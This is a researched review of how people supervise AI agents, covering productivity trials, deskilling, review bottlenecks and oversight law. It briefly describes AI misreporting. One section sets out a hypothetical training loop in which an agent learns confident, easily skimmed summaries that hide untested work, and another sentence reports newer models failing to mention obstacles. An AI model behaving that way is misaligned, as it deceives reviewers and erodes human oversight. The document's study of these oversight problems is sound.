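The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and shouldn't be used to predict what current agents do. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

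Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

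Timing the work had also become harder, because some people did other work while an agent was running. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates, but the experiment can't show how large.

An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that the benefit varied. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to benefit most. So people may have some sense of which tasks to give an agent, even if they misjudge how much time it saves.

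### Does practice with agents help?

There is little evidence, beyond users' own reports, that people get better at using agents with practice. In METR's first trial, people who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and participants showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

Two programmers are too few to show whether people work faster with AI after enough practice. One programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second programmer, who had been slower with AI, corrected their reported Cursor experience to more than 100 hours. According to Becker and colleagues, including this person lowers the estimated speedup for experienced users from 25% to roughly zero.

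People's own reports are much more favourable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains.

Practice could explain this, but people who benefit from AI are also more likely to keep using it. The reported gains may be inflated too. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

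Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. But practice with agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people fixed. For now, skill in the task predicts good results better than practice does. Practice mainly predicts how people supervise and how much they think they gain. Agents have also changed so quickly that some of what people learned in 2025 may no longer be useful.

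### Pairing personalities

People may also work better with an agent whose manner suits them. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with the 1,258 people who had made advertisements with an agent in their larger experiment. Each person answered ten questions about the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers randomly assigned each agent a high or low level of each trait through its instructions.

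The three strongest effects on overall quality were all harmful. The pairings that helped improved separate ratings of the text or images. The table's estimates for those ratings come from the first version of Ju and Aral's main paper.

| Person high in | Agent set high in | Difference in the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Overall quality 0.39 standard deviations lower |
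| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Overall quality 0.29 standard deviations lower |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Overall quality 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Text 0.38 points higher out of 7 |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Text 0.39 points higher |
| Conscientiousness | Openness | Images 0.41 points higher |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Text 0.26 points higher |

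These numbers compare people at opposite ends of a trait, and the differences between most people are much smaller. The 0.39 means that making the agent conscientious did that much more harm for the most extraverted person possible than for the least. Extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so for two people one standard deviation apart, the difference is about 0.08.

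Some of these results could also be due to chance. Five human traits and five agent traits make 25 pairings for every outcome, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if none had any effect. Ju and Aral corrected for this, but separately for each set of outcomes. Extraverted people paired with conscientious agents got lower ratings for text, images and likelihood of clicking, and this result is fairly convincing, with a p-value below 0.001. The result for neurotic people only just passed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.049. No single pairing had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork.

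In the first version of the main paper, Ju and Aral reported that an agreeable agent led extraverted or neurotic people to submit two to three more ads. The published figures imply p-values of about 0.02 and 0.04. With 25 pairings, neither result would remain statistically significant after the kind of correction the later paper uses.

It is also unclear why any of the pairings should matter. Ju and Aral suggest that compliant agents carry out people's bad ideas without objecting. But when working with extraverted people, conscientious agents scored almost the same for questioning them as less conscientious agents did (0.331 and 0.335). The personality instructions had only small effects on how the agents wrote.

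MIT Sloan's press release, *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), overstates the study's findings by calling it "the first real evidence that AI personalization can improve business performance". The researchers estimated about 2.7% more clicks by multiplying the 0.39 by the link between text quality and clicks, rather than by comparing the clicks of well-matched and badly matched teams. They also founded a company that sells AI personalisation.

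### What matching agents to users would require

Ju and Aral assigned the agents' personalities at random, which was the right way to look for useful pairings. The next step would be to use these results to match some people with an agent, give others a good standard agent, and compare their work. The standard agent might do just as well. For example, conscientious agents produced worse text on average, so making everyone's agent less conscientious could bring some of the benefit without a personality test.

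Such a test would have to measure the quality of the work as well as what people like. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with different personalities and opinions. They preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. An agent matched to its user on that basis might be pleasant to work with but slow to point out a mistake. The pairings would also need retesting on new models, since Ju and Aral used only one version of GPT-4o.

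Matching by expertise looks more promising, though it is also untested. An agent could give a novice more explanation and suggest what to check, while letting an expert give a long list of instructions at once. It would have to judge the user's expertise separately for each task, because the same engineer can be an expert in one programming language and a beginner in another.

Most of the people in these studies are programmers or participants who spent 40 minutes making advertisements. METR's survey reached mainly technical workers, about half of them in the United States, and only around 2% of the people METR emailed replied. There is very little evidence about office workers who use agents for months, people whose employer requires them to use one, people with disabilities, or people working in a second language. Usage data also leave out anyone who tried an agent once and never came back.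 Novices are the most likely to give up when a session goes wrong, so researchers may know least about the people who most need a different kind of agent.

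## What does supervising agents do to people's skill and attention?

In the experiment with silent defects, more skilled programmers seemed to fix more of the agent's mistakes. But people keep a skill by practicing it, and they get less practice when they hand most of the work to an agent. Engineers ran into this problem decades ago in factories and cockpits.

### The hard cases left over

Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this leaves people with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Her argument, mostly about industrial plants, goes like this:

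1. The machine does the routine work. The operator watches it and takes over when something goes wrong.
2. Without practice, the operator's skill declines. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may start to overshoot too.
3. Knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the result.
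4. When the operator finally has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job takes more skill than usual.

A programmer who relies on an agent could end up in the same position. The agent fixes the simple bugs, so she gets only the ones it can't fix. She has to find them in code she didn't write, after months of hardly any debugging.

Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants therefore needed automatic alarms, but then someone had to notice when an alarm stopped working. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in, much as someone supervising an agent can click "allow" without reading the command.

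The first operators of automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would probably lack. Many of today's senior programmers likewise learned to code before agents existed. Bainbridge suggested having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

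### Slow to take over

Even a skilled person needs to know what the machine has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system are worse at taking over when it fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program built on human experts' rules. After the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People stayed more aware when they had more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

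This loss can happen within minutes, while skills usually take much longer to fade, and the two problems need different remedies. A developer who still writes code every day may not know what her agent did in the last forty minutes. She needs a good account of its work or a larger part in it. Someone who has forgotten how to debug needs practice, which a better display won't provide.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

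Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They say that users must pursue their own goals while supervising the agent, which leads to approval fatigue and shortcuts in review. They add that, over time, users also lose the knowledge and critical judgement they need to supervise the agent.

Supervising agents may reduce people's attention during a session, erode skills they already have, and keep beginners from learning those skills at all. Anthropic's experiment directly supports the first effect, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The evidence for the other two is less direct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and much of the evidence it cites comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, or from people's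 descriptions of their own difficulties. It also relies on Microsoft's interview study of developers, which Passi co-wrote. That study found plenty of shortcuts, but the interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show that the same people used to review code better.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) has a similar limitation. In 17% of its risk scenarios for workplace agents, workers stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produces. The scenarios are a good reason to look for this problem, but they don't measure how often it happens.

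### Could training make agents harder to supervise?

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Suppose an agent can summarise a code change as either "ready to merge" or "ready to merge, but I didn't test refunds". A tired reviewer may approve the first more quickly. If the agent's developer counts approvals as successes and uses them in training, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have less to question and approve even more.

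The authors rightly call this loop "potential". They cite evidence for parts of it, such as research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them, but they don't show the whole loop in any agent that people use. The loop also depends on how companies train their agents. A company could compare approvals with later events, such as whether the user reversed the change, and stop rewarding summaries that hid a problem. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was.

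They also note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and think this further weakens human correction. But AI feedback might also weaken the loop, because fewer approvals from tired people would enter the training data. For that to happen, the AI judge would have to be less likely than a tired person to approve work because its summary sounds confident.

### Friction, practice and planted errors

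Many of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals make the reviewer think before approving. A reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" The agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. Displays should also help people regain situation awareness.

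Other proposals, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, are meant to preserve skill and attention over a longer period. Regular work without AI is similar to Bainbridge's hands-on period in every shift.

The paper collects these ideas from earlier research and adds a few of its own, but it doesn't test them on people supervising agents. It acknowledges that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The effect of friction could also wear off. Someone who has to answer the same question before every approval may soon answer it without thinking, so friction probably belongs only on decisions with serious consequences.

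Planting known errors in an agent's work, as Anthropic's experiment did, would show whether reviewers catch them. It might also make reviewers more alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. However, Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a machine fail more often on purpose, since operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an employer could use records of missed errors to judge people's performance.

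### Will people adapt?

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' position is that the effects are modest and will shrink as people get used to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Supervising an agent may well be harder, but that doesn't show people can't learn to do it. Fast change also weakens their case, because findings about older tools may no longer apply.

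They have a stronger reply to a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They argue that people need attention to use an explanation, and that no display can remove the fatigue of a long session. The trace experiments support this, since the redesigned display didn't help people catch more errors.

Others expect alignment research to make agents reliable enough that people needn't watch them. The paper argues that nobody has demonstrated this yet and that safety rules require oversight now. In some tests, OpenAI's latest models failed to mention obstacles more often than earlier models did, so newer agents won't automatically be easier to supervise.

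### Learning a new skill with AI

The best experiment on whether AI keeps people from learning used an assistant rather than an agent. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

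According to Anthropic, where the research took place, people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by fixing errors themselves. This is plausible, though the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types.

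They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
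| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Among people who used AI, those who tried to understand the code scored about as well as people without it, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious to begin with.

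The study lasted about an hour and covered one library, which participants didn't need to remember for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more, because their users have even less to do, but they didn't test this.

Other experiments with assistants have found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain was among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

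### Do experts lose skills they already have?

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as losing a skill by no longer using it. That does not describe the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial, who never learned Trio. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI is an assistant here too, marking suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor does the examination.

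*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

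The study is observational, and the AI wasn't the only thing that changed during it. Poland suspended its screening programme partway through, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't rule out other differences or the effects of a heavier workload. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if something other than lost skill was lowering detection. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warned against blaming AI alone.

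A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
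| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. But for experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs roughly from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of two, so it doesn't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The phases came in a fixed order over several years, and the inexperienced doctors may have improved in that time even without AI.

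Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they were used to getting help.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents this as reassuring, although ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

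### Tests with agents

There is much less evidence about agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot and had to write the code themselves or adapt general examples. The students then answered questions about their code and extended it without an agent.

Students who had used the agent understood their code less well than the chatbot group but extended it about as well. The researchers attribute this to the agent's better code, which offset the difficulty of building on code the students didn't understand. Among students who used the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. Students also understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so training agents to write readable code might reduce the problem.

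This is a problem for anyone who has to review or repair the code later. But the experiment didn't test whether students got worse at programming, which is different from understanding one program. It also had no group without AI.

The effect over months may depend on how skill and delegation influence each other. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a person's skill rises when they do a task themselves and moves towards a separate level when they delegate it. People also delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Two programmers who start out almost equally good could therefore end up far apart. The one who is slightly better than the agent keeps doing the work and improves, while the one who is slightly worse delegates, loses practice and then has even more reason to delegate. The model shows how this could happen, but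 it contains no data on people.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less for programmers, and they left questions about writing code out of their quiz. If automated checks become reliable, people might also be able to stop checking some kinds of work. In Anthropic's experiment, human review added almost nothing to the automated check.

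This argument depends on someone noticing when the check itself stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised when she asked who notices that an alarm system has failed. A second check can help only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first, as two similar language models might.

It also assumes that work can stop safely when a check fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it was simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control. A coding agent can usually stop while the developer restores an earlier version, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave both the old and new systems unusable. Someone then has to know how to finish the job by hand.

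Finally, it assumes that people can give up one skill and keep another. Programmers may be happy to stop writing routine code as long as they can still tell when code is wrong. But in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who wrote the code themselves and ran into more errors did best on debugging questions. If that is how people learn to debug, programmers who stop writing code may also lose the ability to tell when it is wrong.

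## How must organisations change when agents do the work?

Reviewers can take breaks and practise without AI, but their employer usually decides how much agent-written work they have to review. If an organisation lets agents produce more without planning how to check it, much of the extra work may not be read properly.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools, so conditions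 were unusually favourable.

Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also got bigger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. compared developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same months, and estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI, because some changes, such as new review bots, reached everyone at once.

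Review didn't keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
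| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, much more than their share of the total did. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had none.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Good code may need no comment, but reviewers would probably have found more to comment on if they had read the additional changes as closely as before.

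The growing volume of code seems to have reduced review of all changes, rather than making reviewers more careless with AI-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written changes as the others, and wrote slightly more comments on them.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is the study's most reassuring result. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or perhaps the human reviews hadn't been catching much. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and often they fix it with another change instead, so the revert rate doesn't capture hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower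 damage.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review, and that 67.5% came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects run by AI developers and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

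### Much more code, slightly more software

Extra code is useful only if it ends up in software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Among those using every kind of AI tool, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

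The first and last figures aren't quite comparable. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work entirely on their own affect releases, because those agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. In their economic model, code and this later human work are poor substitutes for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. A simplified version with invented weights shows what that means. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human work at the next stage, both starting at 1:

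Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If agents double C and H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. To double output, the organisation needs at least 59% more human work, however much code the agents write.

This model fits the pattern in the data, but the researchers inferred the human bottleneck without watching anyone review code. Developers may also have put more changes into each release. Releasing software also doesn't prove that it is useful. The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months grew in none. Either many of the extra apps weren't much good, or people need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

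Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. A smaller team has fewer reviewers, so shrinking teams without moving people to these stages could make the bottleneck worse.

### When output doubles and review hours don't

An invented example shows what an employer can do about the bottleneck. A team produces 100 changes a week and has 50 hours to review them, or 30 minutes each. One change in ten contains a serious fault, and a 30-minute review catches 60% of the faults, so 4 of the 10 faults each week get through.

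Agents then double the team's output to 200 changes, with the same rate of faults, but the team still has only 50 hours for review. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change, they catch only 40% of the faults. The team has four options:

| Option | Changes checked each week | Faults that get through each week |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 30-minute reviews and let a queue build up | 100 | 4 |
| Cut each review to 15 minutes | 200 | 12 |
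| Give half the changes a 30-minute review and the rest an automated check that catches half the faults | 200 | 9 |
| Limit the agents to 100 changes | 100 | 4 |

The queue grows by 100 changes a week. After a month, a new change waits about four weeks for review, and the team will be under pressure to choose another option.

With twice as many changes to check, shorter reviews let through three times as many faults as before. No manager has to choose shorter reviews, because overloaded reviewers will speed up on their own.

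With these numbers, the automated check is better than hurrying if it catches more than 20% of the faults in its half. The results would be better still if the team could identify the changes that would do the least harm if wrong and use the check only for those.

A team that limits its output still benefits from the agents, because it can produce the same 100 changes with less effort and use the time for something else. It could instead spend the saved time on review. With 100 review hours instead of 50, people could spend 30 minutes on each of the 200 changes, and 8 faults would get through, the same proportion as before. This only works if the people who used to write the code can also review it, and can stay attentive for twice as long.

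The company that He and colleagues studied relied on lighter human review and automated checks rather than limiting output, and towards the end it let some changes through without human approval. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than similar changes by the same author. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, alongside any output target. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read, but they didn't test any of these recommendations.

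### From doing the work to supervising it

For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing used generative AI between 2023 and 2025. Wherever companies introduced it, employees tended to move from doing tasks to supervising them. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, for example, doctors tried editing AI-drafted replies to patients instead of writing their own. Some customer service workers went from talking to customers to overseeing a bot's conversations with them.

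Most of these examples involve checking drafts, which is easier than supervising an agent. The companies only started discussing agents near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah see agents as an incremental step from older office software that automated routine clicks and left unusual cases to a person. But they agree that supervising an agent is more demanding, because it can choose its own steps.

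Supervising can be a good job or a bad one, depending largely on which tasks the employer leaves to people. Operators at nuclear power plants have intense but interesting and well-paid work, while people who oversee factory machines often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. Someone who works out why an agent rejected an unusual insurance claim may enjoy the job more than someone who approves product descriptions all day.

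Good supervision also takes expertise. At the drug company BMS, AI helped assemble documents for drug approvals, but Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice couldn't have relied on it, because they couldn't tell whether the output was right. People become experts through junior work, which agents could take over. In a press release about the working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, MIT Sloan (2026) warns that automating entry-level work could leave companies short of people able to check AI output, though it adds that AI could also train experts faster.

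People may also learn less from each other. Several companies used AI to answer questions that employees would previously have asked a colleague, and one financial company worried that its teams were collaborating less.

Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to generative AI. Their evidence is limited, because they studied mainly large, established companies in the first three years of adoption and often interviewed managers instead of the workers whose jobs were changing. Google also helped fund the study. In software, AI coincided with slower hiring of junior staff, but it's unclear whether the tools caused this or employers were acting on what they expected the tools to do.

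Some managers have moved in the opposite direction, from supervising work to doing it. At the company that doubled its output, managers who started using AI increased their pull requests by about 86%, more than any other group. Many of them had probably written little code before. If they now spend more time coding, they may have less time to supervise.

### What organisations could change

Researchers have proposed many ways to organise this supervision, but they have tested few of them with agents.

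One proposal is to give every agent a **named owner**, a person who knows what the agent is for and what it can access, and can switch it off. For an agent that pays suppliers, this might be the head of accounts. Without an owner, an agent could keep running after the employee who set it up has left, using access that nobody remembers granting. This is a sensible precaution, but no experiment described here compares agents with and without an owner.

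**Limited access rights** work even when nobody is paying attention. If the supplier agent's account can prepare payments but not release them, the agent can't send money even if it misunderstands a request. Choosing the limits is difficult. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules for an assistant mostly chose to be asked later, and then approved much of what they should have refused. A security team that sets rules for the whole company might be stricter, but this is untested.

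With **review graded by risk**, a company might let an automated check approve a spelling correction, have one person review an ordinary change and require two for anything that touches payments. Some evidence supports parts of this approach. In Anthropic's approval experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so it seems reasonable to use such checks for a lot of routine work. But the experiment didn't test how well a company can sort its work by risk. The company in He's study let some changes skip human review without a rise in reverts, but the study didn't compare ways of choosing those changes.

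Mitchell and colleagues recommend **rotation and protected practice** to keep reviewers alert and skilled, and suggest dividing long oversight jobs into shifts. These measures are also unproven for people who supervise agents. They take up working hours, so a company under pressure to produce more is likely to cut them first.

That pressure can undermine the other measures too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work shouldn't benefit from approving it, and that employers drop targets that discourage careful checking. A target for merged pull requests discourages it because each change a reviewer holds up counts against the target, and finding the problem takes time away from the reviewer's own pull requests.

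An employer could plant errors to find out whether review is working. Armstrong and Shah suggest rewarding workers for vigilance, and compare random checks to the extra screening at airports. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether regular checks like these make reviewers better. Ordinary records can also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The company that doubled its output already had data showing that silent approvals were rising, but its target didn't include them.

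### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to the machine often has to answer for the faults that get through. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming a person who had little control protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators wrongly concluded from another reading that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

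Early newspaper reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish argues that the attention on the operators hid what others had done, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her examples are a few famous accidents, so they show how this can happen but not how often it does.

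A permission prompt could easily create a moral crumple zone. It records that a particular person allowed an action, whether or not they understood it. If the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had been real, the log would have recorded a tester clicking "allow". It wouldn't have recorded that most other testers did the same, which is much better evidence that something was wrong with the arrangement.

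### Laws that require a human overseer

Governments often require human oversight as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposed laws and other policy documents with such requirements. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that involve facial recognition.

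Green makes two main criticisms. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person.

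Green studied systems that advise officials, such as risk scores for judges deciding whether to release a defendant, rather than agents that act. Human oversight also does some good. In Yan's experiment, people stopped about 60% of an assistant's overreach when they had to approve each action. But a safeguard that misses about 40% shouldn't be the reason for allowing a system that would otherwise be too dangerous.

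Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. Before deploying an agent, a private company could adopt the evidence requirement by testing whether its reviewers catch planted errors.

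Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed than a simple demand for a human in the loop. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
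- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Under another article, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even after those dates, Article 14 generally won't apply to an agent that writes ordinary business software or books travel.

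Article 14 avoids some of the problems Green describes because it names automation bias and puts duties on the designer. But it sets no limit on how many decisions one person can oversee in a day, and no minimum share of errors they have to catch. An employer could give a recruiter a stop button and training on automation bias, then ask her to check 400 rejected applications in a morning, which would be hard to call effective oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that frameworks like the AI Act assume oversight is feasible without properly examining what it involves.

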